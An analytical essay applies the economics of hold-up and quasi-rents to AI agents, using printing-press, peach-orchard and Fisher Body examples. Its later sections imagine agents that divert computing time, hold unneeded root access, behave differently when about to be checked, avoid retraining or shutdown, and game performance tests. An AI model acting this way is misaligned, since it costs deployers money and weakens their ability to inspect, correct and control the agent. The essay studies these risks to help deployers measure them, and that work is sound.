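# Appropriable quasi-rents captured by an AI agent rather than a contracting party

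## What is an appropriable quasi-rent, and who takes it in the standard theory?

In the economics of contracts, hold-up occurs when somebody pays for an asset that is worth much less outside one particular relationship, and the other party exploits that dependence to take part of the return. Economists call the outlay a specific investment. A supplier makes one when it builds machinery to fit a single customer's product, and a power company makes one when it builds a plant beside the only coal mine in the area. Economists developed the theory in the 1970s and have used it mainly to explain why some firms trade at arm's length while others merge.

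The takers in that literature are people and companies. Organisations now also build their work around AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by choosing their own actions. Much of what these organisations build would be of little use with a different agent. If such an agent pursued goals of its own, the organisation's dependence might benefit the agent as well as the company that sells it. Whether the theory of hold-up covers this case depends on what there is to take and on how much the theory assumes that the taker is a person or a company.

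### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the basic definitions in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* and explain them with a printing press. Party A owns the press and prints for publisher B at an agreed $5,500 a day. Running the press costs A $1,500 a day, and the purchase price, spread over the life of the machine, adds $4,000 a day, so A just breaks even. If A moved the press elsewhere, it would bring in the equivalent of $1,000 a day. A second publisher, C, would pay at most $3,500 a day to use it where it stands.

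The quasi-rent is what an asset already in place earns above its running costs and its salvage value:

$5,500 − $1,500 − $1,000 = $3,000 a day

It resembles a rent because A would keep the press running for less. It is only "quasi" because A would never have bought the press for less. The appropriable quasi-rent is the part that B can take before A would do better to switch to C:

$5,500 − $3,500 = $2,000 a day

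B can therefore cut its payment to a little over $3,500 and A will go on printing. A then loses nearly $2,000 a day on its original purchase, but it would do no better by refusing. B needs only a pretext, and in Klein and colleagues' example it claims that the newspaper business is depressed. Without publisher C, A's best alternative would be to haul the press away, and the whole $3,000 would be at risk. The amount B can take depends on A's alternatives as much as on the press, so a better offer from C would protect A even if B were unscrupulous.

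The publisher, B, also depends on the press owner, A. A newspaper that cannot print today loses today's sales, and B may have no other press within reach. A can use this to push the rental above $5,500 by alleging breakdowns or unusually high maintenance costs. Klein and colleagues thought this might be the more realistic danger, because the press owner can easily inflict large losses on the publisher. They added that this kind of opportunism is hard to prove and therefore hard to litigate. Even a plainly illegal threat to pull out the press is credible, because the publisher would suffer losses before a court could act. They saw this effect in the fact that newspaper publishers generally owned their presses, while book publishers, who can plan ahead and send the work to a printer anywhere in the country, generally did not.

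### Monopoly rent and agency rent

A is exposed because moving the press is expensive, which can be true without a monopoly. Any number of printers could have competed for B's business before A installed its press, and new ones may be free to enter afterwards. A monopoly rent can also exist without a quasi-rent. If the law limits the number of presses but an owner can transfer one to another user at no loss, the owner earns extra from the scarcity without depending on any single customer. Similarly, a market with many good AI agents does not by itself protect a deployer (the organisation that runs an agent) that has already built its work around one of them.

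Agency rent is different from an appropriable quasi-rent, although the two are easy to confuse when the taker is an agent. It is what an agent gains because its principal, the party it works for, cannot see everything the agent knows or does. Suppose a firm wants 100 reports from a contractor whose cost is either $10 or $15 a report, and only the contractor knows which. To be sure of getting them all, the firm must pay $15 each, so a contractor with the lower cost gains $500. The firm can reduce that gain by ordering fewer reports from any contractor who claims the higher cost, but then it may not get all the reports it wanted. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, apply the idea to AI agents. They expect the rent to depend on the agent's private information, the nature of the task, how well the principal can estimate the value of the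 work, and competition between agents. How large the rent would be is disputed.

The contractor collects its $500 on the first day, before anyone has made a sunk investment. Hold-up, unlike the contractor's gain, doesn't depend on private information. Even if publisher B knew A's costs to the dollar and A knew that B was lying about being short of money, A would still be locked in. In practice, private information and hold-up often occur together. A press owner can get away with inventing a breakdown because the publisher can't check the story and can't leave.

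### How a competitive market turns into dependence

Many suppliers may bid for a contract at the outset. Oliver Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, explains that once the winner has invested in assets it cannot redeploy without loss, this large-numbers competition becomes an exchange between a few parties, and it remains one when the contract comes up for renewal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Economic Governance* (2009), the background paper for the Nobel prize in economics that Williamson shared that year for his work on these questions, describes a "thick" market becoming a "thin" one. Each side then has more reason to haggle, because there is a larger surplus to fight over, and both lose more if the talks fail.

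Some of this dependence is visible when the parties sign, but some develops later, as in Williamson's example of the skill that people acquire by doing the work. The parties can become dependent in this way without deciding to, and the investment doesn't appear on any invoice.

Studies of real industries mostly support the theory. The Academy singles out Joskow's work on American coal mines and power stations. Contracts were short and fairly simple when other mines were nearby, and longer and more detailed when the alternatives were farther away. In extreme cases, they ran for up to fifty years, or the mine and the power station had the same owner. This is good evidence that firms arrange contracts and ownership as though hold-up were a danger. It is less direct evidence of how much anyone takes, since it consists of contracts and mergers, not money extracted under pressure.

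### Why foreseen hold-up stops investment

An investor who expects hold-up may not invest. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a piece of equipment for one customer. This raises the equipment's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000 but makes it no more useful to anyone else. The $12,000 gain exceeds the cost, so the supplier and customer would together be $4,000 better off. But they settle the price only after the supplier has spent the $8,000, and the customer can then offer $1,000. The supplier accepts because it would lose $7,000 by accepting and $8,000 by refusing. A supplier that foresees this will not adapt the equipment.

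The customer need not be that ruthless for the investment to fail. Suppose the two always split the equipment's value evenly. The supplier would receive $11,000 for an adapted unit and keep $3,000 after its costs, whereas an unadapted unit would bring it $5,000. It still does not adapt. In general, if the supplier receives a share *s* of the value, it adapts only when

*s* × ($22,000 − $10,000) ≥ $8,000

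which means that it must expect to keep at least two thirds. This is the underinvestment result: the investor bears the whole cost and receives a fraction of the benefit, so some worthwhile investments never happen. The Academy credits Grossman, Hart and Moore with the first formal treatments, in which the damage occurs even if the later bargaining is perfectly smooth. The result does depend on the parties being unable to write the investment itself into an enforceable contract. If they can, the problem disappears.

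People do not always behave as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz, whose figures Yao and colleagues report, sellers without a contract invested in 22 of 53 pairs, where the theory predicts none. With a firm option, under which the buyer could purchase at a fixed price or not at all, sellers invested in 50 of 55. Yao and colleagues then gave a game of the same structure to two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The AI sellers never invested without a contract and always invested under the firm option. When asked what they would offer for equipment worth $22,000 that the seller had already adapted, no AI buyer offered more than $1,000.

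Present AI systems can therefore capture the quasi-rent in a textbook hold-up, and can bargain harder for it than most people would. But the models in this experiment bargained for a named principal, under instructions to maximise that principal's profit, and whatever they extracted belonged to the principal. This fits the standard theory, in which a contracting party takes the quasi-rent, except that software did the negotiating.

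### What the theory takes for granted

In all these examples the taker is a party to the contract. Publisher B signed the rental agreement, and the customer buys the equipment. The taker gains money, usually by renegotiating the price, with a demand that the investor can see and has to answer. The theory also assumes that common ownership removes the motive, because if publisher B owned the press, it would gain nothing by cutting the rental. Klein and colleagues made the same argument about the dies that stamp car bodies, and thought it explained why General Motors merged with its supplier Fisher Body in 1926.

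Klein and colleagues noticed in 1978 that these assumptions did not always hold. The owner of a leased machine can skimp on maintenance, which raises the effective rental without changing the agreed one. Someone who buys the machine may still depend on an employee who knows how to maintain it, so labour can hold up an owner too. These are side remarks in an argument about firms and prices, but they matter more when the other side of the relationship is an AI agent.

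### An AI agent in the publisher's place

In the AI version, the deployer takes the press owner's place as the party that has sunk an investment, and the agent takes publisher B's place as the thing the investment fits. *Developer Investment in Agentic Platforms* (2026), which models businesses that build on AI-agent platforms, lists these investments as workflows, tool integrations, testing and task-specific knowledge. Little of what the deployer sinks is machinery. According to *The Headless Firm* (2026), AI may make it cheaper for firms to buy services from one another, but accumulated data and the cost of leaving a central records system can still tie large parts of a business together. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) warn that specialised software firms become more exposed the more closely they tune a product to one general-purpose agent's permissions and ways of ranking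 tools.

Staff habits also belong on the list. Employees learn which requests the agent handles badly, which work they must check and which they can accept as it is. This is Williamson's learning by doing, and much of what they learn would be worthless with another agent.

In each of those three papers, a company such as the platform or the agent's supplier gains from the dependence. This is ordinary hold-up between firms, with unfamiliar assets. The problem is different if the agent itself gains.

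Suppose an agent is worth $30,000 a month to its deployer after all charges. The best rival fits the firm's workflows less well and would be worth $24,000. Switching would also cost $48,000 in rebuilt integrations and retraining, or $2,000 a month over two years. The deployer would be left with $22,000 a month, so it would lose $8,000 a month by switching. This corresponds to the $2,000 a day in the press example. The agent could therefore divert nearly $8,000 worth of computing time every month to purposes the deployer never chose. Even a deployer who knew all about it would be better off keeping the agent, unless there were a cheaper way to stop the diversion.

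Such an agent has signed no contract and probably has no bank account. Carlier and Davidson suggest that this need not change the economics much, since computing power or another useful resource could take the place of a wage. Whether the deployer foresees the loss may matter more. The main harm economists stress is underinvestment, which occurs only when investors expect to lose out. A deployer that regards its agent as a tool doesn't expect this, so it would invest in full and bear the loss afterwards.

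### What it means for an agent to have goals

All of this assumes that an AI agent can take something, rather than merely cost money, which requires it to have goals in some sense. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) contrasts two philosophical accounts of goals. Daniel Dennett holds that a system has goals if attributing them to it lets an observer reliably predict what it does. Jerry Fodor holds that goals are real internal states that cause behaviour. The theory of hold-up requires only Dennett's account, which makes no claim about consciousness or feelings. Economists have long taken a similar approach to people and firms, inferring what they want from what they choose.

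*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a measure of goal-directedness that assumes a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, and scores how well it predicts the agent's behaviour. The paper also notes that behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only if the observer sees everything, can set up test situations at will, and is watching a perfect optimiser whose behaviour carries over to new settings. Agents built on language models are unlikely to meet those conditions. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that what a behavioural measure finds depends partly on the assumptions about goals and agents that its designers built into it.

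These objections count against confident claims about what an agent "really" wants, but they count less against comparing rival predictions, which is all that hold-up requires. An agent might keep its access to a database after the task that needed it has ended. Doing so once could be an oversight. But if the agent does so across many unrelated tasks, and gives up the access only when someone is about to check, assuming that it aims to keep access predicts its behavior better than assuming that it is careless.

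The same kind of comparison can distinguish hold-up from plain waste and agency rents. Waste should not depend on how costly the agent is to replace. An agency rent should be present from the first week, before the deployer has made any sunk investment. Appropriation of a quasi-rent should increase as the deployer becomes more dependent on the agent, and decrease when a good substitute comes on the market.

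## Can something you own hold you up?

Common ownership is the standard cure for hold-up, but as already mentioned, it does not always work. A publisher that owns its press may still depend on the one employee who can maintain it, and then cannot simply fire that employee for neglecting it. Klein and colleagues described this as incomplete integration. The publisher owns the press but not the employee's human capital, the skill and knowledge that exist only in that person. The law prohibits slavery, so the publisher could not buy that human capital at any price.

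The exception appears not to cover AI agents, since a company can own software outright, including everything the software has learned. If the law against slavery is the only thing that prevents employers from fully owning their employees, an owned AI agent should be no more able to hold up its deployer than a printing press is. But if employees can hold up employers for some other reason, owning the agent may do much less to prevent holdup.

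### The peach orchard

Klein and colleagues illustrated the danger from labour with a peach orchard. The fruit is ripe and will sell for $400,000. The farmer has already spent $300,000 on it and still has to pay $45,000 for picking and $5,000 for transport. That would leave $50,000, a normal return on the farmer's capital. The pickers then form a union and refuse to work for less than $390,000.

The $300,000 is gone whatever the farmer does next. The crop's quasi-rent is what it will bring in above the costs still to come:

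$400,000 − $45,000 − $5,000 = $350,000

The union is asking for $345,000 more than the normal picking bill, which is nearly all of the $350,000 the farmer would otherwise have left after picking and transport. If the farmer pays, $5,000 remains and the loss on the season is $295,000. Leaving the fruit on the trees would lose the full $300,000, so the farmer does better to pay.

The demand works only if the union can keep other pickers out. If another crew would come for $100,000, the union could ask for no more than that, and its gain would drop to $55,000. The demand also works only once, since a farmer who expects another such demand will not grow another crop. Klein and colleagues thought this explained why growers of perishable fruit were so hostile to unions in the fields, especially unions with no reputation to lose.

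The farmer in this example already owns the land, the trees and the peaches, and cannot own the pickers, so Klein and colleagues could only suggest remedies that don't depend on ownership. The farmer might have relatives do the picking, or ask the union to post a bond that it would forfeit if it raised its price at harvest time.

### What an owner acquires

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, were dissatisfied with the idea that buying a supplier ends its opportunism. The supplier's former owner becomes an employee who is as self-interested as before, and earlier theories did not explain why becoming an employee would change that person's behavior.

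Grossman and Hart's own explanation begins with the gaps in contracts. Suppose a publisher and a printer agree on a number of copies of a book, but their contract does not mention a second print run. The publisher then learns that another run would be profitable. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more, because the owner of an asset keeps every right to use it that the contract has not signed away. Grossman and Hart call these residual rights of control, and they define ownership as holding them.

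Their model has two dates. At the first, two firms sign a contract and each manager makes an investment, *a*, suited to the relationship. At the second, somebody must take production decisions *q*₁ and *q*₂, which were too complicated to write into the contract. The first manager's benefit is

*B*₁[*a*₁, φ₁(*q*₁, *q*₂)]

where φ₁ stands for the combined effect of the two decisions on the first firm. Each decision belongs by default to the owner of the assets concerned. By the second date everyone can see what needs deciding, and the managers can bargain over it at no cost, so they always reach the efficient decision. Ownership determines how they split the gain. A printer who owns the press can refuse the second run and charge well for agreeing to it. Both managers foresee the split when they invest, and one who has given up control has less reason to put in effort. On this account, buying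 a supplier does not abolish hold-up. It protects the buyer's investment at the expense of the seller's.

A firm that owns a press decides when it runs, but not how carefully the mechanic listens for a worn bearing. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, Klein (1988) wrote that human capital belongs to people "who by law cannot be owned", and that they can behave opportunistically under any form of organisation. Economists call this the inalienability of human capital, a phrase Oliver Hart and John Moore used in the title of a 1994 paper on debt. A firm may not buy a person, and even a firm with every legal right to a person's work still depends on that person to supply the knowledge and the effort. When the worker is software, the firm can legally own it but still depends on it for both.

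### General Motors and the Fisher brothers

For decades, economists' favourite example of ownership solving hold-up was General Motors' purchase of Fisher Body, which made the bodies for its cars. In 1919 the two firms signed a ten-year contract under which General Motors would buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher Body at cost plus 17.6 percent. This promise protected Fisher Body's investment in specialised machinery, but it left General Motors with no other supplier just as closed cars became popular. By 1924 they made up more than 65 percent of General Motors' output. In Klein's 1988 account, Fisher Body took advantage by using too much labour and too little machinery, and by refusing to build its plants next to General Motors' own. Each unnecessary $100 of wages or freight earned it another $17.60. General Motors ended this in 1926 by buying the company.

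*Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (2006) counts five independently written papers, all from 2000, that disputed this story. One was by Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article had started economists asking why firms exist. His *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000) showed that all eight body plants Fisher Body built between 1922 and 1925 stood near a General Motors plant. Klein had relied on testimony by Alfred Sloan, General Motors' president, but Sloan was talking about who should pay for new plants, rather than where they should go. General Motors had also owned 60 percent of Fisher Body since 1919, which the 1978 paper mentioned only in a footnote.

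Until October 1924, a voting trust kept General Motors from using those shares to give orders. Freeland (2000) points out in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration* that after that, General Motors could have outvoted the other shareholders and ended any abuse without buying another share. Freeland concludes from the companies' papers that General Motors was chiefly afraid of losing the six Fisher brothers, whose employment contracts also expired in October 1924 and who knew far more than it did about making closed bodies. It also needed to finance new plants, and it wanted Fisher Body's capacity for itself.

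Klein continued to defend the case, though *The holdup game* (2020) describes how his account evolved between 1978 and 2008. *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors* (Klein, 2007) argues that Fisher Body got General Motors to pay for half of the investment in new body plants, contrary to their original understanding, while the cost-plus terms meant to reward Fisher Body for its own capital stayed the same. *Fisher Body revisited* (Roider, 2006) offers a formal model that supports Klein's view that the jump in demand was pivotal. Coase, however, had learned from visits to American businesses in 1931 and 1932 that customers normally paid for equipment dedicated to their own use, so the arrangement may have been unremarkable. The story about distant plants looks wrong, and whether anything worth calling hold-up happened before 1926 remains in dispute.

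The years after the purchase matter more for the question of ownership. Economists have given two reasons why General Motors should have been safe by then. According to Freeland, Hart argued that the brothers' skills were of little use without the factories, which General Motors now owned. Klein thought that the know-how was spread across the workforce, and that a few managers could not get them all to walk out.

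Neither reason held in 1934. The brothers had taken most of their payment in General Motors shares and borrowed against these to invest in the stock market, and the Depression ruined them. In 1933 they asked for an option to buy 200,000 General Motors shares at the market price of $40, because they expected the shares to recover. General Motors gave them a larger stake in its bonus plan instead. In March 1934 they threatened to leave together, and Sloan agreed to an option on 100,000 shares. Lawyers then advised that neither General Motors nor Du Pont, its largest shareholder, could legally grant one, so senior officers of the two companies supplied the options from their own holdings. William du Pont wrote in a letter that May that most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand "was almost a 'hold up'".

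The threat was credible because General Motors, eight years after the purchase, still did not know enough about its own body business. The brothers had deliberately kept the division separate, and Sloan had let them, hoping to earn their loyalty. The large independent body makers that might have taken over the work had almost disappeared. General Motors held the factories and the labour contracts, but in Freeland's judgement it was arguably more exposed than before it bought them. This is a single case, and Freeland's evidence comes from the side that paid. But du Pont wrote his letter only about two months after the ultimatum, and General Motors' next steps are consistent with it. The company spread the options over three years, made the two eldest brothers retire and took over the management of the division.

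### An AI agent as property

Most deployers rent their agents, so a vendor's interests are also involved. The effect of ownership is easier to see if the deployer downloads an open-weight model, a trained system that its developer has released in full, and runs it on its own computers. Hadfield and Koh (2025) note in *An Economy of AI Agents* that users can modify such models as they wish. The deployer then controls the agent much as it would control a press. It can copy, retrain or delete the agent, and it can keep a backup so that what the agent has learned is not lost, whereas the Fishers could leave and take their knowledge with them.

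An AI agent is more like an employee in the way it fills gaps in its instructions. A printing press cannot decide on a second print run, but an agent told to keep a customer database in order must choose which records to merge, whose files to open and how much computing time to use. The deployer holds the residual right of control over these choices, in Grossman and Hart's sense, and may overrule any of them, but the agent has usually acted before anyone knows there was a choice to make. In their model, both sides can see at the second date what needs to be decided, so the owner can use the right. The right is worth much less when it covers ten thousand small choices a day and nobody looks at most of them.

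The deployer might hope to settle those choices beforehand through training. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing a contract. The reward that a designer specifies for the agent, like a contract, cannot provide for every circumstance, so although developers build these agents to optimise, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to put security flaws into the code it wrote. After this training, the model also advised a user with marital troubles to try hiring an assassin, although it had not done so before and nobody had trained it to.

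Contracts between people are just as incomplete, but custom and law fill many of the gaps. An employee told to cut costs knows without asking not to cheat the suppliers. Hadfield and Koh consider it an open question how to build agents that understand unwritten rules as well as people do.

The comparison with contracts has a limit, because a contract doesn't change what the parties want, whereas training is supposed to shape what the agent pursues. Hadfield and Koh mention that although most people dislike work, a designer could in principle give an agent a reward function that leaves it no reason to shirk, which would make monitoring unnecessary. If training were that reliable, an owned agent would have no purposes of its own to advance through a hold-up. The deployer can also inspect the agent in a way that no employer can inspect an employee, since every calculation takes place on the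 deployer's hardware. But inspection is of limited use because how large neural networks produce their behaviour is still largely a mystery.

Copying an agent weakens the protection against holdup that Klein attributed to having many workers. The workers at Fisher Body had separate interests, so somebody would have had to talk them into a walkout. A deployer that runs 500 copies of one agent has 500 workers with the same dispositions. Whatever one copy does in an unforeseen situation, the others are likely to do too, even without coordinating. Hadfield and Koh have a similar worry about errors, which do not average out when the same agent is at work everywhere. A backup copy also doesn't protect the deployer the way a rival picking crew protects a farmer, because the rival crew is willing to work on different terms, while the copy would have the same goals as the original.

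### When an owned thing can be a claimant

An owned thing can therefore hold up its owner if it has goals that differ from the owner's, controls actions that nobody can specify in advance, and would be costly to replace. If any one of these conditions is missing, the owner has a more ordinary problem. A press that breaks down on the eve of an election may be costly to replace, but nobody gains what the publisher loses. A program that pays invoices by a fixed rule cannot pursue anything else. An agent that the deployer could replace at little cost might still exploit what the deployer cannot see, but its gain would be an agency rent, available from its first day.

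All three conditions are matters of degree, and ownership most directly affects the cost of replacement. General Motors could only keep the Fisher brothers or lose them, but the owner of an AI agent can also try to alter it. In the earlier example, replacing the agent would cost its deployer $8,000 a month. If retraining could remove the unwanted goal for the equivalent of $1,000 a month, the agent could take only about $1,000 a month before the deployer did better to retrain it. The option to retrain limits the deployer's loss in the same way that a better offer from a second publisher limits the owner's loss in the printing-press example. This assumes that the retraining succeeds, which the deployer may find hard to verify.

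### No wage, no exit, no legal standing

Software could be a claimant even though it draws no wage and so has no price to raise. In Klein's 1988 account of hold-up, Fisher Body gained by choosing how much labour to use and where to build, without demanding a higher price. Coase and Freeland denied that this had happened, but they did not argue that such conduct would fall outside the theory. Such choices earn a manufacturer profit, which it can spend on anything, whereas an agent without money would gain only if its goals gave it some use for the discretion or the computing time itself. An economist applying the theory therefore has to specify more about an agent's goals than about a firm's.

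A more serious objection is that an AI agent has no exit. The Fishers could have gone to a competitor, but software on the deployer's own computers ordinarily has nowhere to go. The peach pickers' demand, however, did not depend on other jobs. The farmer pays to avoid losing the crop, regardless of what the pickers could earn elsewhere. The ability to refuse work or do it badly is therefore enough for a holdup.

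An agent's disagreement point, which is what it would get if cooperation stopped, is poor because it cannot pursue any goal after its owner deletes it. In standard bargaining theory, a poor disagreement point reduces a party's share, but not to zero. If the agent and the deployer split the $8,000 a month evenly, an agent with nothing to fall back on would still get $4,000. A deployer could defeat an open demand with a rule never to bargain with software and to delete the agent even at a loss, but that rule would not help with losses the deployer had not noticed.

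Legal standing matters least, because hold-up depends on what the victim would lose by refusing, whether or not a court would enforce the demand. The Fishers got their options after lawyers had said that the companies could not grant them. Hadfield and Koh discuss legal personhood for AI agents as one possible arrangement, under which an agent would need assets of its own that a court could seize, but hold-up does not require this. An agent's lack of standing may even remove some of its owner's defences. The farmer could ask the pickers' union for a bond, or rely on its concern for its reputation. An agent that owns nothing cannot post a bond, and Hadfield and Koh point out that the identity and registration systems that would tie an agent to its past conduct do not yet exist.

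## What could an AI agent take instead of money?

An AI agent without a bank account can gain only from things it can use directly, such as computing time or freedom from supervision. People also take benefits other than money, especially when they control money they are not allowed to keep. Economists have studied such people since at least the early 1960s, and their theories explain much of what an agent could take and what the deployer would lose.

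### Thick carpets and large staffs

Alchian and Kessel (1962), in *Competition, Monopoly, and the Pursuit of Money*, tried to explain why monopolies seemed more easygoing than competitive firms. An American public utility could usually earn about 6 percent on its investment, and if it earned more, its regulator would make it cut prices. Once a utility reached that limit, its owners gained nothing from saving another dollar, so a thick office carpet was in effect free. Alchian and Kessel predicted that utilities would have more lavish offices, more agreeable staff and longer holidays than competitive firms. They did not regard this as inefficiency, because utility managers had the same tastes as other managers and indulging them cost less in lost profit.

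One of those tastes was managers' preference for the company of people like themselves. In a sample of 352 Harvard Business School graduates, 36 percent were Jewish, but among the 74 who worked in finance, transport and utilities, the share was below 18 percent. Alchian and Kessel concluded that managers in protected industries were indulging a prejudice that cost them little. The figures fit their theory, though banks and railways may have excluded Jewish applicants for reasons unrelated to limits on profit.

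Managers can have room to indulge themselves even in unregulated firms. In 1964, before he turned to contracts, Oliver Williamson published a model in which managers have an "expense preference", meaning that they value some kinds of company spending for their own sake. The chapter reprinted as Williamson (1972) builds this preference into managers' utility functions. According to INFLIBNET's *Organizational Goals-III*, a textbook account of the model, managers value staff and spending as well as salary, and can pursue them where pressure from competition and the capital market is weak. Koutsoyiannis (1975), in *O. Williamson’s Model of Managerial Discretion*, explains that this discretion is limited because shareholders require a minimum profit, and managers who fail to deliver it risk their jobs.

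Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger applied similar reasoning to government bureaus in 1974. If a bureau receives $10 million for services it could supply for $8 million, it has a discretionary budget of $2 million. Its managers cannot keep the money for themselves, but they can use it to hire more people.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) explains why a manager who owns only part of a firm runs it differently from a sole owner. If a sole owner buys a $100 perquisite that does nothing for the business, he bears the full cost. A manager with a tenth of the shares bears only $10 of it, so he will buy the perquisite if it is worth $11 to him. An AI agent owns no shares in its deployer, so it bears none of the cost. Unless its goals include the deployer's success or it expects a penalty, it has no reason to pass up even things it would barely value.

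These theories cover several kinds of surplus, and a gain in kind need not come from hold-up. The utility's carpets came out of monopoly profit, and a manager's perquisites may depend on what shareholders cannot see. Alchian and Kessel come closest to hold-up when they discuss trade unions. They argue that members will tolerate officials who spend union money on themselves until the abuses cancel out what the members gain from the union's monopoly. Hold-up is also limited by what the victim would lose by leaving.

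### Discretion

Discretion is choice over how to do the work. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) show how a subordinate can acquire it without anyone granting it. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

In their model, a principal with formal authority chooses one of several projects, or none. At first the projects all look alike, and some would turn out so badly that neither she nor the agent wants to pick blindly. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit of *B*. The agent's favourite would give him a private benefit *b*, such as an easier job or better career prospects, and would earn the principal α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well his favourite serves her interests.

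Both then investigate. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. Each can raise the probability by working harder. An agent who has found his favourite recommends it. If the principal is informed, she ignores him and chooses her own. If she is not, she could still refuse, but then she would get nothing, whereas his proposal is worth α*B* to her on average. She therefore approves it. Her expected payoff is

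*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − the cost of her investigation

and the agent has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

Becoming informed is worth (1 − α*e*)*B* to the principal, so she has less reason to investigate when the agent is more diligent. If *B* is $10,000 and α is 0.6, becoming informed is worth $7,000 to her when the agent succeeds half the time and $4,000 when he always succeeds. Similarly, a deployer has less reason to check a capable AI agent than a poor one, even if both agents have the same goals.

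Aghion and Tirole found that overload and urgency have a similar effect. A principal with many subordinates investigates each one less, and one who must decide quickly may approve a proposal after a cursory look. She may also let an agent start work without approval while keeping the right to stop him. If stopping a project costs her $5,000, she will tolerate any choice that costs her less than that.

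Some loss of control may be worth accepting, because an agent who expects the principal to overrule him has less reason to investigate. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm even does best to overload its managers somewhat, because this makes it credible that they won't overrule their subordinates too often. The benefit depends on the agent working harder when he expects to get his way. If an AI agent investigates every task equally thoroughly, a deployer who loosens control would save on supervision but gain no extra initiative.

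Suppose a deployer asks its agent to choose a design for a new billing system. A simple design would suit the firm best, but the agent recommends a complicated one that leaves it more choices later, and nobody has time to study the alternatives. With the same $10,000 and 0.6, if the deployer is informed 20 percent of the time and the agent 90 percent, the agent decides in 72 percent of cases. Each of those decisions costs the deployer $4,000 on average, which comes to $2,880 per case when averaged over all cases. The deployer could estimate the real figure by having experts review a random sample of decisions and price the difference between the agent's choices and their own. Counting how often managers overrule the agent is less reliable because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, a subordinate who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

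### Resources

An agent can also take computing time, budget or data. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models a firm that hands computing capacity *A* to an AI agent. The agent diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task and uses the rest for the firm. It values the firm's expected profit, but it also values a score that it earns on the unauthorised task, which the owner doesn't care about. It diverts capacity until

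expected profit lost on the last unit = score gained on that unit

The owner in this model knows what the agent wants but cannot enforce how it uses the capacity. Pinter took from Aghion and Tirole the idea that the owner keeps formal authority but cannot undo an allocation once the agent has carried it out.

In Pinter's software example, the agent spends computing time on passing performance tests without delivering the software the firm wanted. The cost to the firm is the income that computing time would otherwise have earned, which may differ from the invoiced price. Suppose the agent diverts 1,000 processor-hours that rent for $3 each. If the firm can easily rent more, it loses $3,000. If it can't rent more and each hour would have earned $8, it loses $8,000. If the processors would have stood idle overnight, it loses little more than the cost of the electricity.

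### Access

Access means permissions, such as the right to read a database or change a server's settings. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) say an agent seeks power when it acquires more than its task requires. They have AI models administer a Linux computer, define the minimum permissions for each task, and look for anything beyond them. One task is to make the computer accept remote logins only from holders of a digital key. It would be a warning sign if the agent also added its own key to the list for the root account, which has full control of the computer. The models they tested rarely sought power in any form.

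The extra key costs the deployer nothing on an ordinary day, but it raises the risk that the agent, or an intruder who takes control of it, will do damage. If the key raises the yearly chance of a $2 million breach by half a percentage point, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, plus whatever the deployer spends on finding and removing the key. Both the probability and the damage are guesses, and it can be hard to say how much access was excessive. Azarm and colleagues had to adjust their automated judges because the judges flagged too many actions as unnecessary. Unneeded access may also make the agent more expensive to replace.

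### Autonomy

An agent gains autonomy when its deployer can no longer effectively review, correct or replace it. It doesn't need any permissions for this if people simply stop checking its work. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. A fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and each round changes it:

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

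Here η measures how strongly the AI's messages build reliance, and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. With η at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, a person who starts out ignoring the advice follows it about 60 percent of the time after ten rounds. Oberman calls the equation a deliberate caricature. It leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own.

One way to measure a person's power is by the value they could still guarantee if the advice they received were as harmful as possible. For example, managers might follow a purchasing agent's suggestions without checking 60 percent of the time. If they could earn $100,000 from a decision on their own, and the worst advice would reduce that to nothing, they can guarantee only $40,000 on average. The other $60,000 is what they could lose to bad advice, though a well-meaning agent might never cause any loss.

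The deployer can estimate the value of an agent's freedom from correction by asking how much it would pay to keep the option of correcting the agent. In the earlier example, the option to retrain the agent limited the deployer's loss to about $1,000 a month instead of $8,000, so an agent that avoided retraining could cost the deployer up to $7,000 a month more. Like unneeded access, this freedom may also make the agent more expensive to replace.

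### Why an agent might want these things

An agent could want computing time or autonomy because its training happened to reward them. Stephen Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that agents with very different final goals would find many of the same things useful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument, known as the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. An agent that wants to make paperclips and one that wants to cure cancer can both do more with extra resources, and neither can do anything after its owner switches it off.

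Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states, each with a reward, and can never leave the shutdown state. They reassign the same rewards among the states in every possible way and ask which first move would be best. For example, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets the agent choose any of three others. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the agent must stay on to get the highest reward. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that moves which keep more options open tend to be optimal for most assignments of rewards.

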